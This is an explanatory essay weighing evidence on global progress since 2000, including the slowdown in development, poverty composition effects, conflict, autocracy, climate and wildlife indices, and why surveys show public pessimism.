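Native Americans have the highest cancer death rate of any group in the American Cancer Society's data. They die of kidney, liver, stomach and cervical cancer at about twice the rate of White Americans. They also have the highest death rate from lung cancer, followed by White and then Black Americans, according to The ASCO Post's *ACS Report Shows 5-Year Survival for All Cancers Combined Has Reached 70%*.

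Smoking explains part of these differences, as it does the differences between states. Kentucky has 96 new lung cancers a year per 100,000 men, compared with 28 in Utah, where few people smoke. Access to care probably matters more than smoking for cervical cancer. Doctors can remove precancerous tissue before it becomes cancer, and screening accounts for all the averted cervical cancer deaths in Goddard and her co-authors' models. The death rate is twice as high among Native American women, which suggests that many of them don't get screening or prompt treatment.

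## Has progress slowed since 2015?

Several of the trends have slowed. Extreme poverty has hardly changed since 2019, child mortality is falling at less than half its earlier rate, and solar electricity has cost about the same since 2023. To find out whether the slowdown is general, four World Bank researchers compared countries' progress on six measures since 1950. They concluded that, on average, progress is now slower than at any time in that period (Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues, 2026, *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*).

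### How the speed score works

Comparing progress in percentage points can give the opposite result from comparing it in proportion. Suppose that over five years poverty falls from 60% to 50% in one country and from 6% to 3% in another. The first country's fall is larger in percentage points (10 against 3) but smaller in proportion (17% against 50%). Mahler (2026), in *A New Framework for Measuring Progress*, explains that each measure favours countries at particular stages of development. The percentage-point measure, for example, puts the second country at a disadvantage because a 6% poverty rate can't fall by ten points.

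The researchers therefore compare each country with others that started from the same level:

speed = years the change usually takes ÷ years the country took

*The Atlas of Global Development 2026* (World Bank, 2026) measures a country's speed of progress by dividing the number of years a change has usually taken by the number the country took. If poverty usually takes ten years to fall from 20% to 15%, a country that does it in five has a speed of 2, and one that takes twenty has a speed of 0.5. The report gives the example of Türkiye, where the share of women who were in the labour force rose from 34% in 2015 to nearly 42% in 2024. Such a rise has usually taken 36 years, and Türkiye took nine, so its speed was 4.

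The usual pace is based on the records of all countries over the past 75 years. The researchers calculate each country's pace over five years and then take a simple average, so a country of one million people counts as much as India.

The method works less well at the top of the range. Few countries have reached the highest life expectancies, so at that level it largely compares those countries with themselves. It doesn't work at all for indicators like forest cover, where countries have not usually made progress.

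### Which indicators have slowed?

Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*, a Mexican university's summary of the paper, reports that life expectancy and electricity supply are improving more slowly than at any time since 1950. Schooling is improving at its slowest pace since the 1960s, and poverty is falling at its slowest since the 1990s. Women's political empowerment, which experts rate for each country, is declining for the first time. The sixth measure is carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of economic output. The "75 years" in the paper's title therefore describes the average of the six measures, since poverty, taken by itself, has fallen more slowly at times during that period.

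In *Tracking Progress in Global Development*, Mahler and Wadhwa (2026) also examine 20 indicators with shorter records and report how the pace of progress has changed for most of them.

| Recent pace | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Slowest on record | Child stunting, undernourishment, under-five mortality, national income per person, clean cooking fuels, cereal yields, measles vaccination, diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccination, jobs in services, safe drinking water |
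| Slower recently | Rural electricity, basic drinking water, basic sanitation, safely managed sanitation, vulnerable employment |
| Accelerating | Internet use, mobile subscriptions, enrolment in tertiary education |

All three accelerating indicators are means rather than outcomes. Internet use is one of them, even though the number of users worldwide is growing more slowly than it did a few years ago, because the speed score compares each country only with others that had the same share online. That comparison allows for the fact that growth has to slow once most people are online.

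Mahler and Wadhwa also estimate that if progress had not slowed over the past decade, 150 million fewer people would be extremely poor, life expectancy would be nearly a year longer, and women's empowerment would be 15% higher.

### Does it matter that every country counts equally?

A simple average of countries can be a poor guide to how people are doing. If progress speeds up in India but slows in three small countries, the average can show a slowdown even though progress has sped up for most of the people in those four countries.

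However, progress has also slowed on the global Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income and gives populous countries more weight. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that the index rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, that is the slowest progress since the index began. Rao's *Human development is falling decades behind* (2026) reports that the number of years children can expect to spend in school has fallen in a third of the world's countries.

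This is useful confirmation, but it isn't fully independent because Mahler and colleagues took some of their schooling data from UNDP. UNDP's projection that the world will reach "very high" human development around 2060 instead of 2030 deserves less weight, because a small change in the annual rise moves the date by many years. A rise of 0.001 a year adds up to 0.035 over 35 years, but at 0.002 a year the world would gain the same amount by about 2043.

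Weighting by population does seem to change when the slowdown in poverty reduction began. Observatorio Global UDLAP dates the general slowdown to around 2010. But figures from the UN Statistics Division imply that about 13% of the world's people were extremely poor in 2015, and the World Bank says the 2019 rate was the same as today's, or about 10%. The annual fall over those four years was therefore roughly

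ln(13 ÷ 10) ÷ 4 ≈ 6.6%

This is about the same as the 6% a year between 2000 and 2013, though rounding could put it anywhere between 5% and 8%. In percentage points, the pace halved, from 1.6 a year to about 0.75. In proportional terms, world poverty kept falling at its old pace until 2019 and then stopped. India probably explains much of the difference between the world figure and the average country, since its poverty fell rapidly over those years and a simple average counts it as just one country. The 2019 rate is a projection, so the date when poverty stopped falling is uncertain.

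### How much is due to the pandemic?

Because progress halted in 2019, COVID-19 is an obvious possible explanation. According to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Reducing Extreme Poverty Grinds to a Halt* (2022), the pandemic was the biggest setback to poverty reduction since 1990. The pandemic can also lower a speed score for years. A country that falls one year behind its usual path during a five-year period will score 0.8, even if it is progressing normally again by the end.

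But the pandemic can't explain a slowdown that began around 2010. Nor does it directly explain why the Human Development Index barely rose in 2025, when the worst was long over and countries might have been expected to catch up. Every developing region is still below its pre-2020 path, according to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026). The pandemic probably deepened the slowdown, and may have done lasting damage through debt and lost schooling, but it seems to be only part of the cause.

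### Could the data or the choice of indicators be responsible?

Some of the measured fall in poverty came from redesigned surveys, so progress could falsely appear to slow once the surveys stop changing. Mahler and colleagues reduced this risk by using poverty data that they had already corrected for these changes.

Missing surveys are harder to deal with. In 60% of low- and middle-income economies, the latest poverty survey is more than five years old, according to Mahler. For those countries, estimates of how fast poverty has changed recently mostly reflect economic growth. The decline in child mortality could have slowed more than the estimates show, because the UN's model extends earlier progress where there are no new data.

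Outsiders can't easily repeat the whole calculation. *Reproducibility package for The World Is Developing At Its Slowest Pace* (2026) provides the code and most of the data, but the electricity data must be bought and the poverty data are available only on request. Another World Bank team has verified that the code produces the published results, which rules out some mistakes but doesn't test whether the method is sound.

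The researchers chose the six long indicators partly because they had data back to 1950. That is reasonable, but it leaves out a lot, including solar costs and cancer. The 20 shorter series make it much less likely that the result came from an unlucky choice of indicators. They provide fewer than 20 independent checks, though, because two are vaccination rates, four concern water and sanitation, and several others depend heavily on national income.

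Social Progress Imperative's *New Report Reveals Stagnation in Global Social Progress* (2026) also reports stagnation, based on an index of 57 social and environmental outcomes in 171 countries. The stagnation was at first due to declining rights and more recently to worse results for safety, environmental quality and health. The index goes back only to 2011, so it can't show whether progress was faster in earlier decades.

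### Why world poverty can slow when no country does

The fall in the world poverty rate would have slowed even if every country had kept its old pace. For example, say two countries have 100 people each. If the first starts with 80 poor people and halves that number every decade, while the second stays at 40, their combined poverty rate falls from 60% to 40% in the first decade but only to 30% in the second.

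| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor people in the fast country | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Poor people in the stagnant country | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 60 | 50 |

The total falls by a third in the first decade, a quarter in the second and a sixth in the third, although neither country has slowed down. The slowdown in the total is a composition effect. The fast country has fewer poor people left, so its progress counts for less in the total.

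Population growth can turn the slowdown into an increase in the number of poor people. If the stagnant country's population grows by 2.5% a year and its poverty rate stays the same, it has about 84 poor people after 30 years. The total then falls from 120 to 91 after 10 years and 86 after 20, but rises to 94 after 30.

The real world resembles this example. In the 1990s more than two-thirds of people in China and Indonesia were extremely poor, and now fewer than a tenth are, according to Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025). In Madagascar, GDP per person is about the same as in 1950. Average income there is below the poverty line, so even with equal incomes, everyone would be extremely poor.

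*Past, Present, and Future* (Mahler, 2026) finds that between 1980 and 2019, 85–95% of the world's extremely poor people lived in countries that had reduced poverty over the previous decade. Now fewer than half do. The population is growing by nearly 2.5% a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. Around 2000, it was growing only about twice as fast in the poorer countries.

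In 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, Max Roser predicted that rapid progress would end because the poorest economies weren't growing. His prediction is some of the best evidence that the composition effect matters. Trends at higher poverty lines also support it. Poverty at $4.20 and $8.30 a day has continued to fall at its earlier pace, according to Crónica Viva, as one would expect if incomes in the middle of the world's distribution are still growing and those at the bottom aren't.

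The composition effect doesn't explain the main result of Mahler and colleagues, because they compare each country with its own starting point and ignore population. A weaker version could still affect their poverty series, because a country that has ended extreme poverty can make no further progress, and the average speed falls if the fastest countries drop out for that reason. But life expectancy can still rise in every country, so the slowdown there must have another explanation.

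Comparing the two estimates of how many more people are poor because of the slowdown shows roughly how much each effect matters. The World Bank's figure of 243 million comes from extending the world's 2000–13 trend, which included China's decline in poverty. The figure of 150 million assumes that progress had kept its earlier speed, but allows for the end of China's decline. The comparison suggests that a bit less than two-fifths of the larger figure reflects composition and the rest a real loss of speed. This split is only approximate because the estimates use different periods and methods.

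### Why are some countries stuck?

Mahler identifies 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050. Thirty-three of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption. Seven, including Sudan, Haiti and Afghanistan, have all three problems.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that these problems keep the countries poor. Poverty can also contribute to conflict, and a government with little revenue will find it hard to manage an economy well. Other possible causes include vulnerability to droughts and floods, high debt and inequality.

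### What could happen by 2030 and 2050?

The projections for extreme poverty differ mainly in how fast they assume poor countries will grow.

| Source | Year | Assumption | Extreme poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Statistics Division | 2030 | Current trajectory continues | About 9% |
| Our World in Data | 2030 | Growth matches forecasts made in 2025 | 793 million people, down from 831 million in 2025 |
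| World Bank | 2030 | Growth matches 2015–24 | Above today's 9.8% and 811 million people |
| Mahler | 2050 | Countries stay on their current paths | About 15% |
| World Bank | 2050 | Every country matches South Korea's past pace | 1.2% |

The first two projections are nearly the same, since 793 million people would be about 9% of the world's population in 2030. The World Bank's latest projection is gloomier because it extends growth rates from 2015–24 instead of relying on forecasts. Those years included the pandemic recession, so the projection in effect assumes that the next few years will be about as bad on average. That may be too pessimistic, but Fortune (2026) reported in June that the World Bank expected global growth of just 2.5% this year, the weakest outside a recession in nearly two decades, after a conflict in the Middle East drove up oil prices.

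Our World in Data's projection to 2030 is part of a longer one, in which the number of extremely poor people starts to rise after that year. The projection assumes that growth reaches rich and poor equally, as do the World Bank's estimates for years without surveys. A government could therefore reduce poverty below the projected level by expanding cash payments to poor families.

If 15% of a world population of about 9.7 billion were extremely poor in 2050, that would be more than 1.4 billion people, over 600 million more than today. If the 43 struggling countries matched South Korea's pace, there would be fewer than 120 million. They are unlikely to do so, because South Korea was one of the fastest-growing economies in history. But it is also unlikely that countries now stagnating or getting poorer will continue to do so for another 25 years, as the 15% scenario assumes. China and India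 also seemed stuck for long periods before they grew.

Other targets are even further away. Mahler and colleagues find that 54 countries, at their current pace, are more than a century from the standards associated with becoming a developed country. Yet some poor countries are improving quickly. Undernourishment in Senegal has fallen four times faster than in other countries at a similar level, according to the World Bank's *Development Against the Odds*. Ten countries with high poverty rates, most in Sub-Saharan Africa, could bring extreme poverty below 10% by 2050 on their current paths.

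## What got worse over the same years?

Several measures have worsened since 2000. More people die in armed conflicts, about three times as many have been driven from their homes, and a larger share of people live under autocratic governments. The record on hunger, in the last row of the table, is mixed. The values for 2000 are approximate.

| Measure | Around 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in organised violence | under 100,000 | 244,600 in 2025 |
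| People forcibly displaced | just under 40 million | 117.8 million in 2025 |
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% in 2005 | 74% in 2025 |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement | 25 billion tonnes | 38 billion tonnes in 2025 |
| Warming above the pre-industrial level | 0.7°C | 1.43°C in 2025 |
| US deaths from drug overdoses | 17,400 | about 80,000 in 2024 |
| Share of people undernourished | 13% | 7.8% in 2025 |

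### War and displacement

Organised violence directly killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). The Uppsala Conflict Data Program bases its count on news and other reports of individual events. At least 94,700 of these people died in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Armed groups and governments killed another 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians. That was more than five times as many as the year before, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

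The death rate from conflict has roughly doubled since 2000, from about 1.5 to 3 per 100,000 people. The increase would be far larger if measured from 2005, because a war between Ethiopia and Eritrea raised the total in 2000. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) calls the 2025 toll the highest since 1994, but Poleg notes that the program's own series shows a higher toll for 2022, about 317,000. The main weakness of the data is that they leave out unreported killings and people who die of hunger or disease because of a war.

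The UN refugee agency's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026) reports 117.8 million refugees, asylum seekers and people displaced within their own countries at the end of 2025. That is one person in 70, compared with about one in 160 in 2000. The total includes everyone still displaced, however long ago they fled, so it can keep rising when fewer people are fleeing. Among refugees, 70% have been in exile for at least five years. The agency has also widened its categories since 2000, which exaggerates the increase somewhat.

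The number of displaced people fell by more than five million in 2025, the first fall in a decade. This isn't entirely good news, because Iran and Pakistan had expelled many of the Afghans who went home.

### Democracy

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate elections, courts, the press and other institutions in each country. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the share of people living in autocracies rose from 50% in 2005 to 74% in 2025. India, which has nearly 18% of the world's people, went from democracy to autocracy in that time and accounts for about three-quarters of the rise.

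The size of the decline depends on how much each country counts. If all countries count equally, the index is 10% below its 2012 peak and back at its 1995 level, so it has fallen only slightly since 2000. Weighted by population, it is 30% below its 2003 peak and back at its 1978 level. Weighted by GDP, it is at its lowest in more than 50 years. Nord and colleagues prefer the population-weighted version because they don't think gains in the Seychelles make up for losses in India.

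The direction of change is harder to dispute. Freedom of expression improved in 52 countries and declined in five over the decade to 2000, but it improved in 11 and declined in 44 over the decade to 2025.

The index's main weakness is that it relies on experts' judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show much less decline, and that experts may have become gloomier. V-Dem's researchers replied that they found little sign that experts had, and that counting lost elections misses pressure on courts and the media. The line between democracy and autocracy is also uncertain. V-Dem counts 87 democracies, but measurement error means there could be from 74 to 95.

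### Climate and wildlife

Greenhouse gas emissions reached another record in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026). Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement has risen by about half since 2000. Most of the increase came from population growth, since emissions per person rose only from about 4.1 to 4.6 tonnes. Researchers calculate these emissions from fairly reliable records of fuel use, but their estimates for farming and deforestation are much rougher. They measure temperature with thermometers on land and at sea, and a single year can be unusually warm because of El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific.

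The harm to people so far is less clear. The United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) reports that deaths in disasters fell by 65% from the previous decade, while the number of people affected more than doubled, to 123 million a year. The fall in deaths is probably due partly to better warnings and partly to chance, since the earlier decade included Haiti's 2010 earthquake.

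The Living Planet Index, the best-known measure of wildlife populations, fell by 73% between 1970 and 2022, according to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026*. More than half of that fall came before 2000. The index is a geometric average of proportional changes in thousands of monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, so the fall does not mean that the world has lost 73% of its wild animals.

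Suppose researchers monitor two populations. One grows from 10,000 animals to 11,000, and the other shrinks from 100 to 10. The average change is

√(1.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33

so an index of the two falls by 67%, although the total number of animals has risen. In the 2024 edition, 50% of populations were declining and 43% were increasing, as Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024) points out.

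A few records can therefore have a large effect. *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) found that four annual counts of a single viper population turned a 72% increase for Europe and northern Asia into a 17% decline. Those vipers were the only reptiles or amphibians with data for the region in the mid-1970s, so they represented all the others. WWF's partners no longer use that population in the global index, but the index's figures for other groups of animals still depend on one or two populations in the early years.

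The size of the decline also depends on how the data are weighted. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reported a decline of 58% between 1970 and 2012 when regions and groups with more species counted for more, and 20% without weights. The weights compensate for sparse monitoring in the tropics, but they also give great influence to the places with the least data. The 73% figure is therefore weak evidence for the size of the loss. Toszogyova and colleagues don't conclude that wildlife is doing fine, and separate data on extinction risk also show a worsening trend.

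### Drugs, alcohol and suicide in the United States

Drug overdoses killed about 17,400 Americans in 2000 and nearly 108,000 in 2022. Deaths then fell to about 80,000 in 2024 and, according to provisional counts, fell further in 2025. Deaths caused directly by alcohol, mostly from liver disease, rose from about 20,000 in 2000 to just under 50,000 in 2023. Suicides rose from about 29,000 to 49,000 over the same period. After adjusting for age and population, the increase in suicides was roughly a third.

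These figures come from death certificates, so they are nearly complete. Their main weakness is that a coroner often has to guess whether an overdose was deliberate, and a deliberate one counts as both an overdose and a suicide.

The rise in the American suicide rate, like the rise in depression among American teenagers, is a trend in one rich country and doesn't represent the world. The World Health Organization estimates that the global suicide rate has fallen by about a third since 2000, so suicide could be cited as evidence of either decline or progress, depending on which rate is used.

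### Hunger

The Food and Agriculture Organization, a UN agency, estimates the share of people who regularly get too few calories for a normal, active life. That share fell from about 13% in 2000 to 7.7% in 2015, began to rise slowly in 2017 and jumped during the pandemic. It has since fallen from 8.6% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2025, or 645 million people, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026).

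Hunger is much less common than in 2000, but the past decade brought almost no net progress. About 800 million people were hungry in 2000. Down To Earth's *Around 8.2% of world’s population affected by hunger last year* gives a figure of 577 million for 2015, citing the 2025 edition of the UN's hunger report. The number is now higher than in 2015, though revisions to the estimates may account for part of the difference.

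The world total also combines opposite regional trends. Between 2010 and 2025, the number of hungry people rose from 171 million to 309 million in Africa and fell from 396 million to 292 million in Asia, according to Knowledge4Policy's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), a summary on a European Commission website.

The estimates come from a model that combines national food supplies, population data and, where available, household surveys. According to Our World in Data's *Share of people who are undernourished*, they cover only calories. A family with plenty of maize and little else doesn't count as hungry, even if it is among the 2.69 billion people who couldn't afford a healthy diet in 2025.

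### How much can five indicators prove?

Conflict deaths, displacement, autocracy, carbon emissions and American overdoses have all worsened since 2000, while extreme poverty, child deaths, internet use, solar costs and American cancer death rates have improved. Neither group of trends shows by itself whether the world as a whole is getting better or worse.

Suppose there are 20 reasonable indicators, of which 12 improved and 8 worsened. Of the 15,504 possible lists of five, 792 contain only indicators that improved and 56 contain only indicators that worsened. Someone choosing at random would get five improvements only about 5% of the time, but someone who knew the results could get them every time. If 18 of the 20 had improved, a random list would show five improvements 55% of the time. A list of five improvements could therefore mean that nearly everything is improving or that the author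 left out what got worse.

A writer can also be selective in choosing the country, starting year and unit. Three methods reduce this selectivity, but each also requires judgement.

### Targets fixed in advance

Governments published the targets of the Millennium Development Goals in advance, so they couldn't pick their successes afterwards. The world met about three and a half of the 14 targets that researchers could assess numerically, according to Our World in Data's *Now it is possible to take stock* (2018). It met the targets for reducing poverty, closing the gap between girls and boys in schooling, and reducing new infections with malaria and tuberculosis. It also met the safe drinking water half of a target that included sanitation. The worst failures were environmental.

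Malaria became more common after the world met its target for reducing it, rising from about 59 cases per 1,000 people at risk in 2015 to about 64 in 2024. Maternal mortality and hunger, like child mortality, fell substantially, but not fast enough to meet their targets.

The Sustainable Development Goals have 169 targets for 2030. *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (United Nations, 2026) assesses the 139 that have enough data.

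| Progress since 2015 | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| On track or met | 15% |
| Moderate | 21% |
| Marginal | 32% |
| None | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

As many Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) targets have gone backwards as are on track. Yet 68% have seen at least some progress, so a headline could fairly report either failure or improvement from the same table. News On AIR's *Only 36% of global SDG targets on track, says UN report* (2026) reaches 36% by counting moderate progress as on track. A separate assessment by a UN-backed research network projects that the world will achieve 16% of the targets by 2030, according to WAME's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026).

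This is better evidence than a list drawn up afterwards. But the governments that negotiated the goals had their own interests, and none of the targets is about free elections. Trend data are scarcest for climate action, gender equality, cities, and peace and justice. If trends in these areas are worse than average, as they may well be for peace, the UN's count is too favourable.

### Composite indices

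Another approach is to combine several indicators into one number. The Human Development Index, for example, is a geometric average of its three parts:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The world's score rose from about 0.65 in 2000 to about 0.76 in recent years. All three parts improved, so the index would have risen with any positive weights. When some parts improve and others decline, the weights can determine whether the index rises or falls, as these invented scores out of 100 illustrate.

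| | Then | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 50 | 70 |
| Political freedom | 60 | 45 |
| Average with equal weights | 55 | 57.5 |
| Average with 30% on survival | 57 | 52.5 |

With equal weights the world got better, and with 30% on survival it got worse. If w is the weight on survival, the change in the composite is

20w − 15(1 − w)

which is zero when w is 15 ÷ 35, or about 43%. Someone who gives survival more weight than that will see progress. No further data can settle the matter, because the two sides would be disagreeing about what matters.

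The choice of scale can also change how much each measure counts. Stretching the freedom scale so that the same loss counted as 30 points instead of 15 would make the composite fall by 5 points, even with equal weights. The Human Development Index avoids weighing survival against freedom by leaving out political freedom. It also leaves out war and the environment, though since 2020 its publisher has offered a version that lowers countries' scores for their carbon emissions and use of materials.

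### Life satisfaction surveys

Surveys let people decide for themselves how much each gain or loss matters. Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Ratings have risen in much of Central and Eastern Europe and fallen in the United States and Canada. But Gallup's worldwide survey began in 2005, so it has no figures for 2000.

People also get used to their circumstances, so someone whose life has become safer may give the same answer as before. The surveys include only living people, so if a country halves its child mortality and the children who would have died grow up to report average satisfaction, the national score won't change. The surveys also barely reflect damage that will mostly affect people decades from now.

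### Should survival and basic income count for more?

People who think the world has improved on balance can accept every loss described here and still argue that survival and a basic income matter more than most other things. A person has to be alive and fed to benefit from a free press, and few people in any culture would put the free press first. The fall in child deaths is also much larger than the rise in deaths from conflict and overdoses. About 5.2 million fewer children died in 2024 than in 2000, while conflict killed roughly 150,000 more people in 2025 than in 2000, and overdoses killed about 60,000 more Americans in 2024 than in 2000. The fall would still be much larger if each extra conflict death came with several more from hunger and disease.

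This argument is strong about human lives up to now, but weaker for anyone who values wildlife or political freedom for its own sake. It also assumes that the gains will last.

Critics argue that ecological and political losses may later undo the gains in survival and income. The clearest evidence comes from war, which has already reversed gains in some places. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the share of people who are undernourished rose from 27% in 2014–16 to 40% in 2023–25, and the United Nations estimates that the war in Gaza erased 77 years of human development.

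The case for democracy is more mixed. The economist Amartya Sen observed that famines don't occur in functioning democracies, where governments have to answer to voters and the press. Yet China achieved the largest fall in extreme poverty on record without free elections.

The ecological argument depends more on forecasts. WWF estimates that about half of global GDP, some $58 trillion, comes from work that depends on nature in some way, but this figure doesn't show how much a given loss of wildlife would reduce output. In 2010 Ciara Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues examined why human wellbeing had kept rising while ecosystems declined. They found that growing food production explained much of this and that technology had made people less dependent on local nature, but they couldn't rule out a delay before the damage reached people. A delay is certain with climate change, because carbon dioxide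 builds up in the atmosphere and much of it stays there for centuries.

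## Why do many people think the world is getting worse?

Pollsters have tested what the public knows about two of the five trends, extreme poverty and child mortality, and most people get both wrong. In *Perils of Perception* (2017), a survey commissioned by the Gates Foundation, Ipsos asked 26,489 people in 28 countries whether "the proportion of the world population living in extreme poverty" had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the last 20 years. It had fallen by about two-thirds, but 52% said it had increased and only 20% knew it had decreased. Ipsos asked a similar question about the child mortality rate in developing countries.

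| Country | Poverty fell (correct) | Poverty rose | Child mortality fell (correct) | Child mortality rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 35% | 51% | 77% | 12% |
| Kenya | 37% | 55% | 69% | 22% |
| Nigeria | 25% | 64% | 58% | 23% |
| China | 49% | 21% | 52% | 14% |
| India | 35% | 41% | 52% | 24% |
| Sweden | 30% | 39% | 38% | 20% |
| United States | 15% | 51% | 26% | 26% |
| Hungary | 9% | 68% | 33% | 21% |
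| Japan | 9% | 32% | 20% | 13% |
| All 28 countries | 20% | 52% | 39% | 23% |

Ipsos labels everyone else "don't know", although people could also answer that nothing had changed, so that group probably mixes the two answers.

People were much less pessimistic about child mortality than about poverty. Of those who named a direction, 63% were right about child mortality, compared with 28% for poverty. Half of all respondents knew that fewer mothers were dying in childbirth than in 1990. But respondents estimated, on average, that 38% of the world's one-year-olds were vaccinated against at least one disease, when the actual share was 85%.

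Our World in Data's *Most of us are wrong about how the world has changed* (2018) points out that people in poorer countries often answered more accurately. Part of the difference could come from Ipsos's use of online panels in most countries, since an online panel in India in 2017 left out most Indians. Online panels can't explain the high scores on child mortality in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, where interviewers met people face to face.

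### Are people just guessing?

In 2017, the Gapminder foundation asked people in 14 rich countries whether the share of the world's population in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed more or less the same, or almost halved over the previous 20 years (*Fact Question 3*). Only 9% correctly answered that it had almost halved, ranging from 2% in Hungary to 25% in Sweden and Norway, according to Gapminder's *In the last 20 years, the proportion of the world's population living*.

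Guessing can't produce a score that low. If a share k of people know the answer and the rest pick at random, the share who get it right is

k + (1 − k) ÷ 3

which is never below a third. Over the whole quiz of 12 questions, Gapminder found an average of 2.2 right answers, when guessing would give 4. About 15% of people got every question wrong. Only (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, of people guessing at random would do that.

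The choice of questions is more open to criticism. Gapminder left a 13th question, about climate experts' forecasts, out of the score because 87% of people got it right. Including it would raise the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still below the 4.3 expected from guessing. The answer options also matter a little. Ipsos asked only about the direction of change, and 9% of Hungarians and 30% of Swedes answered correctly, slightly higher shares than in Gapminder's survey the same year.

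Later rounds gave similar results. Gapminder's *Survey Results* reports that 12% of answers overall were right on the question about how poverty had changed over 20 years. Colombia and Jordan scored 5%, the same as France and Spain, so living in a poorer country doesn't guarantee a better answer. Gapminder has also used the $3.00 poverty line, telling people that roughly 40% of humanity was extremely poor in 1980 and asking for the share today. Just 8% of people in the United Kingdom and 18% in Sweden chose the right answer, 10%, over 30% or 50%.

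### Are they answering about their own country?

When asked about the world, people may think of what they have seen themselves. The Ipsos results fit this quite well. China had the largest fall in poverty and the most correct answers, while 64% of Nigerians said that poverty had risen, as it has in Nigeria over the past decade. A Senegalese mother who knows that fewer children die than when she was young and a Hungarian who has watched a local factory close may both be judging the world by their own experience, but only hers happens to match the world trend.

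But people also misjudge other countries when asked about them by name. In a pilot study, Gapminder collected about 60,000 responses in the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil to questions about the progress of 197 individual countries. People were roughly right about the West but underestimated progress elsewhere. Their own surroundings can't fully explain these errors, unless they assume that poor countries haven't changed in decades.

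Many people prefer the past when pollsters ask about their own countries. In Ipsos' *Is Life Getting Better?* (2025), a survey of 23,772 adults in 30 countries, 44% said they would rather have been born in 1975 and 24% in 2025. South Korea was the only country where more people chose 2025 than 1975. Answers about particular parts of life were more mixed.

| In your country | Better in 1975 | Better in 2025 |
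|---|---|---|
| Quality of the environment | 61% | 18% |
| Safety on the streets | 55% | 20% |
| How happy people are | 55% | 16% |
| Living without fear of war | 40% | 23% |
| Living standards | 38% | 38% |
| Quality of education | 35% | 40% |
| Quality of healthcare | 24% | 52% |

People do notice large material gains. About living standards, 80% of South Koreans, 70% of Singaporeans and 66% of Poles say they are better now, but only 21% of the French do. In the United States, half of respondents say living standards were better in 1975. The typical American household has a higher income after inflation than it did then, but it spends a larger share on housing and college, so some of these respondents may be accurately describing what they can't afford.

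The question about when to be born is partly about the future, because someone born in 1975 has already lived through 50 fairly safe years in most of these countries, while a baby born in 2025 faces whatever the climate is like in 2080. Pew Research Center (2017) found that 65% of Germans and 64% of Swedes thought life was better than 50 years earlier. Yet in the later Ipsos survey, 46% of Germans and 51% of Swedes would choose to be born in 1975. People may have become more pessimistic in the eight years between the surveys, but the difference in wording probably matters as well. Pew also found that people's view of the current economy strongly predicted their answer, which suggests that many were judging the present more than comparing two periods.

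### Slow gains and sudden bad news

In 2000 about 27,600 young children died on an average day. By 2024 the number was about 13,300. Over those 24 years, the daily number fell on average by less than two from one day to the next. No newspaper would report so small a change, but it would report a massacre or an earthquake, which happens in hours. Gapminder notes that slow trends almost never make the news, though it says it doesn't know exactly where people's misconceptions come from.

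Readers may also prefer bad news. Upworthy, an American website famous for clickbait, tested its headlines between 2013 and 2015 by randomly showing visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments. In a headline of about 15 words, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

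Those are proportional changes to a low rate. On average, 1.39% of views led to a click, so one more negative word would raise clicks per 10,000 views from 139 to about 142. That increase is still useful to an editor who tests every headline, and thousands of such choices could make the news as a whole gloomier.

The experiments are good evidence that negative wording attracts clicks, because they randomly assigned readers to see different headlines for the same story. They are weaker evidence that people simply like alarming news. Words linked to sadness attracted clicks, but words linked to fear reduced them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Upworthy also presented itself as a positive outlet, so its readers may differ from those of an ordinary newspaper. Robertson and colleagues measured clicks, so their study can't show whether negative headlines make people more pessimistic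 about the world.

### Have people always seen moral decline?

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) analyzed 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people were becoming less honest, kind or moral. Most people said yes on 84% of the questions, and they said so about as often in the 1950s as in the 2010s. The results were similar in 59 other countries.

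Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at surveys that asked only about the present, such as whether strangers are usually helpful or whether the respondent had been mugged in the past year. If morality had been declining for decades, these answers should have got worse. They barely changed, so the researchers concluded that the decline is an illusion.

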